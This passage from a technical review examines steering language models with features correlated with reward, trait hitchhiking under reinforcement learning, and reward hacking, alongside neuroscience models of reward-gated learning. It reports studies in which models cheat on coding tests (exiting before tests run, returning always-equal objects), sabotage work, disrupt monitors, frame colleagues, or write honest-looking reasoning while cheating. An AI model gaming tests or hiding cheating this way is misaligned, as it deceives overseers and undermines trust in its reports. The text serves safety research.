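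Few features have both a high input score and a high output score. In samples from every layer of Gemma-2 2B and 9B, features with high input scores were typically in the first half of the layers, while those with high output scores were typically in the last third. CorrSteer-A takes one feature from every layer except the first, so about half of its 25 features in Gemma-2 2B come from layers where output scores are usually close to zero. These features can still affect the answer through later layers, but the output score would not predict that effect.

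Steering worked better when Arad and colleagues discarded features with low output scores. They counted how many of a feature's 20 tokens appeared in each short continuation. The average rose from 0.5–0.6 without a filter to 1.1–1.4 with a threshold of 0.9, while random subsets of the same size gave no significant improvement. This test is partly circular because the score and the count use the same tokens.

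AxBench provides a more independent test. A language model scores the steered text from 0 to 2 on whether it expresses the intended concept, follows the instructions and reads well. Filtering features with a threshold of 0.1 raised the score for Gemma-2-9B from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20, a gain of 86%, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31, a gain of 21%. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement because they compare against AxBench's original results rather than their own unfiltered features. Asking for the concept in the prompt, without steering, scored about 1.07.

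### Effects on confidence, and whether readable features steer better

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, propose a measure that needs no list of tokens. They amplify one feature and measure the change in the model's confidence in its likeliest next token:

Δ*C* = log *p*(likeliest token, unsteered) − log *p*(likeliest token, steered)

A large change in either direction makes the feature a candidate for steering. The table gives the average AxBench scores for each way of selecting features.

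| Selection | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Wang and colleagues report a 52.52% improvement over the output score, but this figure is the difference between the two methods' percentage gains over no selection. In a direct comparison, their method scores 41%, 37% and 13% higher than the output score.

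They also trained 90 autoencoders to test whether those with more interpretable features steer better. A language model described each feature and predicted which new texts would activate it, and its success rate was the interpretability score. They compared the autoencoders' rankings on interpretability and steering with Kendall's coefficient, which, ignoring ties, is the share of pairs on which two rankings agree minus the share on which they disagree. Before feature selection, the coefficient was 0.298, so the more interpretable autoencoder of a pair also steered better about 65% of the time. After they selected features by change in confidence, it was 0.08, or 54% of pairs, which is statistically indistinguishable from no relationship.

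This result means that choosing an autoencoder for its readable features is a poor way to get effective steering. It compares whole autoencoders, though, so clearly labelled features within one autoencoder might still steer better than obscure ones.

Neither the output score nor the change in confidence measures whether a feature improves the answer. The confident-tone feature would probably score high on both, because it changes which words the model writes. A feature that helped the model choose correctly between A and B could get a low output score, since no fixed list of tokens corresponds to a correct answer.

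### Correcting missed medical emergencies

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to correct models that overlook medical emergencies. They used 400 short patient cases, of which doctors had judged 144 hazardous and the rest harmless. Qwen 2.5 7B, a general-purpose model, detected 65 of the hazardous cases (45%), yet a linear probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982.

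The 53-point gap that Basu and colleagues describe between knowledge and behaviour compares two different measures. AUROC measures how well the probe ranks cases, while the detection rate also depends on the model's threshold for flagging a hazard. A model could rank every case perfectly and still miss half the hazards if that threshold is too high. The probe does show that the information was available to the model.

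One intervention used Steerling-8B, which has 33,732 built-in medical concepts that a user can turn up or down. Another raised 20 hazard-associated autoencoder features in Qwen. A third added difference vectors, computed by subtracting the average activation on missed hazards from the average on detected ones. Adding these vectors is close to outcome-correlated steering without an autoencoder.

| Model and intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost |
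|---|---|---|
| Steerling, hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling, random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen, autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, difference vector at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, difference vector at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Qwen, random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

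At strength 1, the two difference vectors and a random direction each corrected as many cases as they spoiled. The difference vectors did better at higher strengths, so the claim in the paper's full title that such methods "cannot correct" errors is too strong. Still, the best vector left 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected.

The autoencoder result is harder to interpret. Basu and colleagues found 3,695 features associated with hazards, but raising the top 20 to their average strength in detected cases, or to twice that, changed no verdicts. They suggest that later layers compensated for the edit. Alternatively, the autoencoder may have been poor. They trained it on only 62,662 tokens, and it had an average of 1,455 active features per token, compared with about 50 to 820 in the autoencoders Wang and colleagues trained. Random features had no effect either, so this part of the experiment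 doesn't show that the edit could have changed an answer. Amplifying a feature already known to alter the output would have been a useful check.

### Predicting side effects before steering

Testing every candidate feature for side effects takes a lot of compute. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, investigated whether statistics that take little compute could predict which features would have large side effects. In each of four models, Duan added 300 features one at a time and measured each feature's stability and collateral spread. Stability is how consistently a feature pushes the output in the same direction across texts. Collateral spread is how many features in a later layer change noticeably, relative to the size of the effect on the output.

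A regression predicted both properties from statistics such as how close a feature's direction is to other features' directions and how strongly the feature directly promotes tokens. These predictions were better than those based only on how often or how strongly the feature was active.

Duan then used new text to compare features that the regression rated as clean with those it rated as messy. In GPT-2 small, the clean features were more stable and disturbed fewer other features. The results were weaker for the two models in the CorrSteer experiments. In Llama-3.1-8B, clean features had about 26% less collateral spread but were not significantly more stable. In Gemma-2-2B, they had only 4% less collateral spread and were no more stable.

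The most informative statistic also differed between models, so an operator would have to refit the regression for each one. Disturbing other features does not necessarily harm the model's abilities. Duan's method could shorten a list of candidates, but the operator would still have to test the steered model.

### Steering resistance and null results

Steering sometimes works at first, and then the model recovers while the steering is still active. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, call this endogenous steering resistance. They asked models to explain various subjects and amplified an unrelated feature at every token. In one example, they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probability and amplified a feature for body positions. The model began with instructions about standing and sitting, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!"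 and then explained probability. A judge model scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75.

Llama-3.3-70B started again in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers, and in 3.8% its final attempt was better than its first. Four smaller models recovered successfully in less than 1% of answers, and no model started again in 7,892 answers without steering. Recovery was most common at intermediate steering strengths, because weak steering left little to correct and strong steering produced repetitive text from which the model seldom recovered.

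Part of the explanation is that the model's output depends on what it has already written. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model an off-topic opening, it corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases. But on-topic text in the context explains only about half of the improvement after a correction. When they removed 26 features associated with self-correction, restarts fell from 7.4% to 5.5%, while removing random features did not reduce them.

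A grader that looked only at the end of the probability answer could conclude that the body-position feature had little effect. If steering doesn't change the final score, the feature may be irrelevant, but the steering may also have been too weak, the model may have another way to reach the answer, or it may have recovered partway through. A feature that encourages cheating could look harmless in one test and cause cheating at another strength or with another prompt. The prompt can have a large effect. Telling Llama-3.3-70B to get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic raised its restart rate from 7.4% to 31.7%. An operator can tell some of these explanations apart by checking the token probabilities immediately after editing the activations, trying several strengths and reading whole answers.

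Resistance probably doesn't explain the null results on multiple-choice tests, because a model can't start again within a one-letter answer. Resistance was also rare, though the 3.8% figure includes only explicit restarts, and silent recovery may be more common. McKenzie and colleagues did not test steering towards harmful content. There is little reason to expect resistance to protect against steering towards a feature like confident tone, since a confident answer is still on topic.

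### What a test for reward hacking needs

To detect reward hacking, a test must show whether the intended result improved, not just the score that CorrSteer-P's pruning step checks.

The operator should test steering on held-out prompts that were not used to choose the features, the layer or the steering strength. Basu and colleagues computed their difference vectors from the same 144 hazardous cases they used for testing, so some of the 19 corrections might not carry over to new patients. The held-out prompts should also vary the format and the order of the options, because Nourbakhsh and colleagues found that the direction of a feature's effect was not stable when either changed. If a gain disappears when the options are reordered, steering has probably changed the model's preference for certain letters or positions.

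Testing on held-out prompts doesn't reveal a biased grader, so a second grader should score the same answers by the intended goal. The grader in the medical experiment searched for keywords and often missed urgent advice phrased in the third person, such as a recommendation to contact the patient's doctor. A refined grader raised Qwen's measured detection rate from 45.1% to 72.9% with no change to the model, a bigger gain than any steering method achieved. Basu and colleagues argue that the flaw affects steered and unsteered answers equally, but this is true only if steering doesn't change the phrasing. A vector that only made the model address the patient directly could have appeared to correct missed emergencies.

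If the original grader's scores rise on held-out prompts but the second grader finds no improvement, steering has probably exploited the original grader's errors. The second grader needs to check only a small random sample of answers, so it can be a doctor reading the replies, as in the confident-tone example. The operator should not use the second grader's scores to choose features or strengths, because the program would then select for that grader's errors too.

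The test also needs to cover behaviour that the steering was not meant to change. The medical experiment's comparison of methods leaves out false alarms on the 256 harmless cases, so a vector that made the model call everything an emergency would have scored perfectly. CorrSteer's extra refusals on HarmBench looked like a pure gain until XSTest measured refusals of harmless requests. Some of the test tasks should require long answers, because one-letter answers can hide serious damage to the model's writing. The operator should steer with all the chosen features at once, as in actual use, and compare the results with those for equally active random features. In Steerling-8B, the 17 corrections from the hazard concepts would have looked like evidence that the method had found the right concepts if there had been no random concepts for comparison.

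## Training experiments: reward-correlated traits under reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with gradients also amplifies traits that merely accompany high scores, even when every score is correct. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) calls this trait hitchhiking and compares it to a breeding experiment that the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began in 1959. Belyaev selected silver foxes only for tameness, but within a few generations the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails.

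### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price published an equation for how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. Soubki and colleagues derive the same equation for a training step. Their population consists of prompt-answer pairs, and each pair's share of the population is its probability. A trait score *s* measures a property of a pair, such as the number of goblins in the answer or the strength of an autoencoder feature. The trait level *T* is the average score, E[*s*].

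A training step makes some answers more likely and others less likely. Let *ω* be a pair's new probability divided by its old one, so that *ω* = 1.2 means the pair has become 20% more likely. Averaged over the old probabilities, *ω* is exactly 1, because the new probabilities must also add up to 1. The step may also change the score of a given pair from *s* to *s* + Δ*s*. The new trait level is then E[*ω*(*s* + Δ*s*)], and the change is

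Δ*T* = E[*ω* *s*] − E[*s*] + E[*ω* Δ*s*]

Since E[*ω*] = 1, the first two terms are the covariance of *ω* and *s*, which gives the Price equation:

Δ*T* = Cov(*ω*, *s*) + E[*ω* Δ*s*]

The covariance is the selection term, which is positive when answers with the trait become more likely. The other term, transmission, is the change in the trait within the same answer. Transmission is zero for a property of the text, such as the number of times it mentions goblins, because the text stays the same. An internal feature can become stronger or weaker on the same text because training can change how the model represents that text.

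Suppose that half of a model's answers to a question are right, and that 60% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones include a table. An update raises the share of right answers to 80% by making every right answer 1.6 times as likely and every wrong one 0.4 times as likely. The share of answers with a table rises from 50% to

0.5 × 0.6 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 56%

although the grader gave no credit for tables. If all the answers became right in this way, 60% would have a table, and the trait would stop spreading.

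The selection term is closely related to CorrSteer's steering coefficient. If training eliminated every wrong answer to a question with success rate *p*, *ω* would be 1/*p* for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, and the selection term would be Cov(*s*, *y*)/*p*, the same formula as the reward-related part of the coefficient. But training changes the model's answers and not the questions, so *ω* averages 1 for each question separately. The selection term therefore compares only answers to the same question and, unlike CorrSteer's correlations, doesn't increase when a feature is more active on easy questions.

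### A trait that the reward ignores

Soubki and colleagues first applied the equation to a table of probabilities, with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. Each answer had a hidden quality that determined its chance of a reward. Some answers also had a trait that was correlated with quality but did not affect the reward. Over 2,000 updates with GRPO, which scores each answer against others to the same prompt, the trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative. The equation matched these changes exactly, but it is an identity when all the probabilities are known, so the simulation illustrates hitchhiking and does not test the equation.

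Selection can spread a trait only if some answers already have it, but the trait can be rare at first. In *Countdown-Code*, models learned to reward hack when only 1% of the example solutions in supervised training contained a hack. Later reinforcement learning amplified the behavior and spread it to other kinds of tasks.

A language model has too many possible answers to list, so the terms have to come from samples. Soubki and colleagues tried this with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Most versions of the training included a hint from the user, such as "My guess is B", which was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the version. The reward was 1 for the correct option and 0 for any other, regardless of the hint. Each run had 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight answers to each question.

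The models then answered 512 questions, each with two different wrong hints. The test measured how much more often a model chose a wrong option when the hint named it, with 0 meaning the model ignores hints and 1 meaning it always copies them. When hints had been right half the time in training, one run in three produced a model that followed almost every wrong hint. When they had been right 75% or 90% of the time, two runs in three did. The measure stayed near zero when training hints were 10% or 25% accurate and when there were none. The models trained without hints learned the arithmetic, answering 99% of questions correctly when no hint was present.

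A model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, so copying the hints earns more reward than guessing only if they are right more often than that. This probably explains why no run learned to copy when the hints were 10% or 25% accurate. Even with 90% accurate hints, copying earned less reward than correct arithmetic would have, so the runs that copied seem to have settled on a strategy that was easier to find.

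Hint-copying is therefore a less pure case of hitchhiking than the foxes' floppy ears, because copying a hint did produce correct answers during training, whereas floppy ears did not make a fox tame. The experiment still shows that an error-free reward can teach a habit that fails when conditions change. The sampled selection terms also accounted for the change well. Averaged over three runs, the final estimate was within 0.016 of the measured value in every condition.

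### Fifteen features on GSM8K

Soubki and colleagues' other experiment is the closest available to outcome-correlated steering, because they chose features in nearly the same way as Cho and colleagues. They sampled eight answers to each of 300 GSM8K questions from Qwen3.5-2B-Base and correlated each feature's max-pooled strength with correctness. They kept the five features with the highest correlations (about 0.26), the five with the lowest (about −0.38) and five controls near zero. Each feature had to be active in at least 10% of answers.

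They then trained the model with GRPO for 20 updates, in three separate runs. The autoencoder read layer 12, and only the layers after it could change, so the transmission term was zero. Features that had correlated positively with reward generally became stronger, and those that had correlated negatively became weaker. The controls ended close to where they started. Across the ten reward-correlated features, the estimated change at each update correlated at 0.98 with the change measured on separate answers, with a slope of 1.02.

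The high correlation mainly shows that 512 sampled answers per update are enough to estimate an identity. The direction of the changes is more informative, because it suggests that gradient training amplifies the kind of feature CorrSteer would select, although ten features in one small model are limited evidence for a general rule. The test questions came from the same pool throughout, so differences in question difficulty cannot explain the changes.

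When Soubki and colleagues let all the layers change, transmission became important for some features. Its average size was 55% of the observed change for the five positive features but 2% for the five negative ones. One feature, with an initial reward correlation of 0.26, lost strength in all three runs during the first three updates. Selection raised its level by about 0.10 as answers on which it was active became more common, but transmission lowered it by about 0.15 as the feature became weaker on any given text. A feature's correlation with reward is therefore a guide to the effect of selection, but the total change can go in the opposite direction.

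Steering reverses this order. Adding a feature's direction first strengthens the feature on any text, which is a transmission effect, and this then changes which answers the model chooses.

### Why hitchhiking is not reward hacking

Hitchhiking, unlike reward hacking, can happen even when the reward is correctly specified. A trait only needs to be more common in the answers that training makes more likely. OpenAI's goblins were a case of misspecification because the reward itself tended to score creature words higher, and correcting the grader would fix that. If goblins had instead been more common in answers that deserved high scores for other reasons, they would have been hitchhikers, and correcting the grader wouldn't have helped.

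Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty, *λ* times the trait score, from the reward. This only works if someone has already noticed the trait. The penalty could also lower the reward for good answers that have the trait, so the choice of *λ* matters.

The Price equation accounts for changes but doesn't predict them, because calculating *ω* requires the model's probabilities after the update. In the hint experiment, runs with equally accurate hints ended up with opposite habits, and the equation fitted both. The GSM8K features stopped changing after three to five updates, while the model's accuracy kept improving. Predicting that plateau would require a theory of how *ω* changes over training, which the equation doesn't provide.

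### New features or existing ones?

If reinforcement learning mostly strengthens features that a model already has, steering might achieve some of the same results. Testing this means following features through training, which is difficult because the same feature would have different numbers in autoencoders trained separately on each version of the model. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a single autoencoder on activations pooled from the original model and all later versions, so feature 4,974, for example, is the same direction throughout.

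The main model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was trained on mathematics and saved every 50 steps up to step 600. It received a reward only when it put the right number inside the right answer tags. Most of the change occurred in about ten of the 12,288 features, and it was much larger near the end of the network than in the middle. The features that strengthened responded to arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and the edges of mathematical formulas, while features for the people, objects and units in a problem weakened.

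Du and colleagues then steered the original model with the strengthened features.

| Model | Right answer in the right tags | Right answer, any format | Used the tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Steered, strength 10 | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| Steered, strength 20 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 3.3% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Du and colleagues say that steering recovers about 80% of the gain from training, though in this table it does slightly better than training. Either way, most of the gain comes from using the tags. Apart from the collapse at strength 20, the differences in the middle column are within the margin of error. As with CorrSteer on MMLU, the score rose mainly because the model put answers it could already produce into the right format.

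Another 2,000 steps of training did improve the mathematics, raising accuracy in any format from 30.0% to 40.8%. Steering could not reproduce this part of the effect. Du and colleagues identified a set of features that the trained model needed for arithmetic, and removing them cut its GSM8K accuracy from 35.8% to 24.2%. But setting the same features to a target strength in the original model raised accuracy by only about 6 percentage points, compared with 34 from training. The features stayed active while the trained model wrote but faded in the original model, so steering at a constant strength apparently doesn't recreate whatever keeps them active at the right times.

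Du and colleagues took 29 problems that a different model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, solved only after reinforcement learning. They sampled 64 answers to each from the original version, which solved all 29 at least once. Training had made rare solutions common, as selection does. This doesn't settle whether reinforcement learning can also create new features. Du and colleagues describe a synthetic test of this but report no results from it.

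In one of their runs, the model also learned a shortcut. After heavy training, its answers to the training problems shrank from 205 tokens to 9, little more than the tagged answer, while the reward stayed high. The model still wrote solutions of normal length for problems outside the training set, so testing it only on new problems would not have revealed the change.

### From cheating to wider misbehaviour

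Reinforcement learning is also associated with more cheating in tasks that resemble deployment. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared two models with the same architecture and initial training data on tasks that required tools. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on examples, exploited loopholes in 0.4% to 0.8% of cases. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from initial training to reinforcement learning, did so in 12% to 16%. The models' later training differed in more than the use of reward, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of reward.

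More worryingly, a model that learns to cheat on one kind of task may misbehave on others. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported this in 2025 after using reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks from the company's own training. Models that learned to cheat on the tests also sabotaged work, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share their developers' aims. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, because nobody trained the models on the wider misbehaviour.

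In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. The coding tasks had three loopholes. For example, a program could exit before the tests ran or return an object that counts as equal to anything. In one version, the prompt described the hacks and told the model not to use them. In another, the model first trained on about 70,000 invented documents, such as news articles and blog posts, that described the hacks.

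With the hacks described in the prompt, all four models learned to cheat in most settings. After training on documents, only the two Olmo models did. These runs had some of the highest rates of wider misbehaviour:

| Model and run | Average over all tests | Monitor Disruption | Frame Colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 12.8% | 4% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 10.0% | 10% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 6.3% | 9% | 25% |
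| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

Most of the effect in the 7B model comes from one of the six tests, Frame Colleague. Without it, the first run's average would be 2.4%. The 7B model also misbehaved more over a control run where the hacks were disabled, which makes its increase harder to attribute to cheating. The 32B model's increase over its control was clearer, but the documents alone had already raised its score before reinforcement learning began. Golechha and colleagues note that this did not happen in the Anthropic experiment.

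When training penalised the model for departing from the original model's token probabilities, it still cheated, but its written reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. Without the penalty, the model reasoned openly about the hack and misbehaved more often in other settings. A reviewer who relied on the reasoning would therefore have found cheating harder to detect in the runs with the penalty, which otherwise looked safer.

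Learning to reward hack may not lead to wider misbehaviour when models have not been told about the hacks in documents or prompts. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B learned to cheat often on a more varied set of coding tasks and sometimes used new tricks on unfamiliar ones, but their scores on the six tests of wider misbehaviour did not rise. Both models can still become broadly misaligned through supervised training on bad examples. One possible explanation is that documents about reward hacking link it to a malicious character, and training then strengthens both. However, the training tasks, the models and the amount of training also differed, and any of these could explain the result.

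Soubki and colleagues propose hitchhiking as another route to emergent misalignment. This could happen if hostile traits were more common in high-scoring answers during training. The Price equation is less helpful for behaviour on unrelated prompts. It still gives the change correctly, since the probabilities of those answers have changed, but those answers were never ranked by reward. The equation doesn't explain why training on coding tests should affect a conversation about a colleague, which depends on how models generalise.

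### Is learning without gradients safer?

Only a few experiments compare reward hacking with and without gradients, and none of them tests outcome-correlated steering. The most direct comparison uses evolution strategies, a method that makes many slightly altered copies of a model, scores each one and moves the weights towards the better copies. If *θ* is the list of weights, *ε*ᵢ the random change to copy *i* and *Z*ᵢ that copy's score relative to the others, the update is

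*θ* ← *θ* + (*α*/*N*) × (*Z*₁*ε*₁ + *Z*₂*ε*₂ + … + *Z*_N*ε*_N)

Like REINFORCE and unlike CorrSteer, this multiplies random noise by reward.

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) rewarded Qwen-2.5-7B for short answers, training it either with GRPO or with evolution strategies, which used 30 copies of the model at a time. When GRPO had little or no penalty for departing from the original model, it sometimes hacked the reward by producing short answers made of nonsense symbols. A somewhat larger penalty prevented this. Evolution strategies never produced such answers, even without a penalty, and earned similar rewards of 0.89 and 0.92 in two settings, compared with 0.87 for the two versions of GRPO that sometimes hacked.

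The result is encouraging, but it covers only one reward and four runs per setting. Qiu and colleagues do not report how many GRPO runs hacked the reward, and they left the models that hacked the reward out of the averages, so the GRPO figures describe only the runs without hacking. With a penalty of 0.0167, GRPO reached an average reward of 0.91 without hacking, so the advantage of evolution strategies is over poorly tuned GRPO.

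They give two reasons. GRPO samples each token at random and may by chance produce a nonsense symbol that scores well, whereas the altered copies in evolution strategies always choose their most likely token. Evolution strategies also favour weights that still score well after small changes, so they would not favour a hack that works only with very particular weights. This is plausible, but an easy hack such as sounding confident could survive those changes, and the experiment did not include one.

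Evolution strategies can have side effects of a different kind. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on four tasks in turn, using either evolution strategies or GRPO. The two methods reached similar accuracy, but evolution strategies changed the weights 87 times as much as GRPO after the first task and about 90 to 107 times as much after the later ones. Accuracy on MMLU, which was not a training task, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. On a test of following instructions, however, scores rose by 2.2 points with evolution strategies and fell by 1.3 with GRPO.

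Nearly all of the larger change was noise. With only 30 copies, random changes that have no effect on the reward don't cancel out completely, and over *T* updates to *d* weights they add up to a distance of about

*α* × √(*dT*/*N*)

For *α* = 0.00075, 4 billion weights and 100 updates, the formula gives a distance of about 87, and Hoy and colleagues measured 87.3. After all four tasks it gives 173, which matches the measured distance. The features CorrSteer picks by chance are a similar problem, since both problems arise from having few scores and many things to adjust. Hoy and colleagues did not measure reward hacking.

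*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) shows that a gradient-free search can learn to hack its reward. The search method, GEPA, improves a model's instructions without changing its weights. One language model answers questions, and a second reads the answers and their scores and proposes better instructions. In one task, half of the multiple-choice questions came with a hint at a wrong answer, and only the hinted answer earned a reward. Another task rewarded the model for agreeing with delusional ideas, but only if the user trusted AI. A third asked for self-criticism but used a grader that could lower an answer's score because of it.

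Optimising the instructions generally increased hacking and lowered the true reward. Biddulph and Carroll also trained the same model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, with reinforcement learning on these tasks, which took about 20 to 160 times as many answers as optimising the instructions. The two methods' hacking rates cannot be compared fairly, because in most of the GEPA runs Biddulph and Carroll explicitly told the second model to look for hacks.

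Instructions that caused frequent hacking usually described the hack in plain words, while models trained with reinforcement learning mentioned it less consistently in their reasoning. Deleting these instructions reduced hacking and raised the true reward. The labels on CorrSteer's features are a much weaker guide to behaviour than an explicit instruction, such as one to agree with trusting users.

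### Using steering vectors to separate cheating from honest solutions

If a direction in the activations reliably represented cheating, developers could use it during training to keep cheating out of a model. One attempt used gradient routing, which directs the updates from unwanted examples into a set of weights that can be removed. To identify which of Qwen3-4B's own solutions were cheating, it used a steering vector made from about 20 pairs of cheating and honest solutions to programming problems.

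At first, the method reduced cheating from 32% to zero, but so did a vector built from texts about vampires and werewolves. Most of the cheating examples came from a different model, so almost any meaningful direction could separate them from Qwen3-4B's honest ones. When all the solutions came from Qwen3-4B, no vector built without labels for the real solutions scored above 0.5 on a classification measure where 1 is perfect, while a direction fitted to the true labels reached 0.69.

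A variant skipped the classification and used the difference between cheating and honest solutions to set the starting values of two sets of removable weights. After training, the model cheated in 53% of cases, and removing the set intended for cheating reduced this to 19.5%. But the rate was still about 22% when the two starting directions were swapped, so most of the improvement may have had little to do with the direction. Each figure came from only 32 test problems. A vector can change how often a model cheats and still be a poor detector of which solutions are cheating, so an operator who finds a "cheating" direction still needs another way to check individual answers.

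## Simulated neurons and animal experiments: known biases of reward-gated learning

Simulated neurons that learn from a broadcast reward make some predictable mistakes, and flies, mice and monkeys make related ones. CorrSteer has the same bias only when the same cause is present. For example, failing to subtract an average can distort a single calculation, whereas other biases develop only over many rounds of learning.

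### When the average reward is left in

A small leftover reward is enough to stop some three-factor rules from learning. In *Functional Requirements for Reward-Modulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity*, Frémaux, Sprekeler and Gerstner (2010) simulated five nerve cells that received the same 50 input signals in every one-second trial and had to learn to fire at particular times. After each trial, all their connections received the same number, which depended on how closely the five cells together had matched their targets. A perfect match scored 1. A cell that fired 30 spikes for a 30-spike target, each about 8 milliseconds off, scored 0.8.

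The signal that changed the connections was this score minus its recent average, plus a constant that the researchers varied. With the constant at zero, both R-STDP and R-max learned the task. With a constant of about a quarter of the signal's standard deviation, R-STDP failed. With a constant below about −0.4 standard deviations, it left the cells further from their targets than before training. R-max, which subtracts the expected activity, still learned. Larger constants made its updates noisier, but a lower learning rate and 80,000 trials instead of 5,000 compensated for the noise. R-STDP still failed with these changes, so its problem was bias, which more data could not fix.

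Without any reward signal, spike-timing-dependent plasticity makes a cell fire earlier and earlier when the same input repeats. R-STDP with a positive constant produced the same bias, and with a negative constant it made the cells fire too late.

When the cells must learn several input patterns, subtracting one average reward shared by all the patterns brings the constant back, as it did for the animal with two tasks. Any gap between the patterns' rewards then widens. When Frémaux and colleagues subtracted a separate average for each pattern, R-STDP learned at least 32 patterns at once. With a shared average and more than one pattern, R-STDP did worse than a network whose connections were all equal and never changed.

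Some dopamine may be present even when no reward arrives, and connections may keep changing between rewards. According to Kerr, Grayden and colleagues (2014), in *Coexistence of Reward and Unsupervised Learning During the Operant Conditioning*, these connections would grow or shrink without limit in ordinary R-STDP without a subtraction. In their alternative, dopamine acts separately on the strengthening and the weakening of connections, as experiments on rat hippocampal cells suggest it does. The two processes balance at the normal dopamine level. If a reward then boosts strengthening by a larger proportion than weakening, a cell that fires irregularly will fire more. This worked in simulations, so a brain may not have to remove the leftover term if another process can balance it.

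An error in the learning rule can also change a network's connections greatly while having little effect on its behaviour. In Loewenstein's model of a choice between two options, this happens when a tenth of the average activity is left unsubtracted. The model compares two groups of cells with the same average activity, so the leftover term raises both sides equally. The network is still pulled slightly towards choosing the two options equally often, and it becomes more sensitive to any built-in preference for one of them.

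Animals seem to subtract expected reward, though perhaps not completely. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* (Bech, Crochet and colleagues, 2023) reviews experiments on inhibitory cells near the dopamine cells in the midbrain. These cells signal the reward the animal expects, and their input reduces the dopamine response by that amount. In monkeys, dopamine cells stop responding to a fully predicted reward. In mice, they usually still respond somewhat, perhaps because mice judge time less precisely or had less training.

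CorrSteer meets the conditions for two of these problems, because it selects features using one average score for all prompts and doesn't subtract an average from the coefficient. It takes a single step, so nothing grows without limit. However, the cancellation in Loewenstein's model doesn't apply to CorrSteer, because it requires equal averages on the two sides of a comparison. Features A and B in the six-answer example had different averages (2.5 and 20.5), and steering adds features' directions instead of comparing them.

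### Variation from trial to trial

A reward can strengthen only activity that occurs. *A Learning Theory for Reward-Modulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity with Application to Biofeedback* (Legenstein, Pecevski and Maass, 2008) models an experiment by Fetz and Baker in which monkeys reliably learned, within a few minutes, to raise the firing rate of a single cell in the motor cortex. A meter showed the monkey the rate, and the monkey received food for raising it.

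The model had 4,000 cells, and the same reward signal reached all 142,813 connections between its excitatory cells. In one simulation, the signal rose whenever cell A fired and fell whenever cell B fired. A's firing rate rose and B's fell, and the changes reversed when the researchers swapped the cells' roles after ten minutes. The average firing rate of 20 other cells, chosen at random, stayed the same.

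This kind of learning requires cells that fire spontaneously and vary from trial to trial. If the rewarded cell never fires by itself, its connections cannot grow stronger. Legenstein and colleagues suggest that the cortex's variability, which most theories of computation treat as undesirable, may serve to make this learning possible.

CorrSteer similarly requires that a feature vary across the unsteered answers. If a feature is inactive in all of them, its variance is zero and its correlation is undefined, so CorrSteer cannot select it even if amplifying it would help. Features that do vary can still be confounded with the prompt, because their variation is not random.

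### More units, slower learning

When many units affect the same reward, each one's contribution is harder to detect. Suppose that *N* units each vary randomly between +1 and −1, and that the reward is the sum of their effects:

*R* = *g* (*ξ*₁ + *ξ*₂ + … + *ξ*_N)

To estimate the first unit's effect, a learning rule multiplies the reward by *ξ*₁. Since *ξ*₁² = 1, the result is

*R* *ξ*₁ = *g* + *g* *ξ*₁ (*ξ*₂ + … + *ξ*_N)

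The first term is the effect that the rule should learn. The rest is noise from the other units, with a standard deviation of *g*√(*N* − 1). Averaging over *T* trials reduces this to *g*√((*N* − 1)/*T*), so it takes about *N* trials to make the noise as small as the effect, and several times more to get a reliable estimate.

Only the units that influence the reward add noise to it, and they can be a small fraction of the network. In the model of the monkey experiment, only one or two of the 4,000 cells affected the reward. Frémaux and colleagues also simulated a harder task in which 200 output cells jointly controlled a movement. The learning rates that worked best were 0.15 for R-STDP and 0.0625 for R-max, compared with 1 for the five-cell task. These lower rates are consistent with slower learning in larger groups, but the inputs and initial connection strengths also differed.

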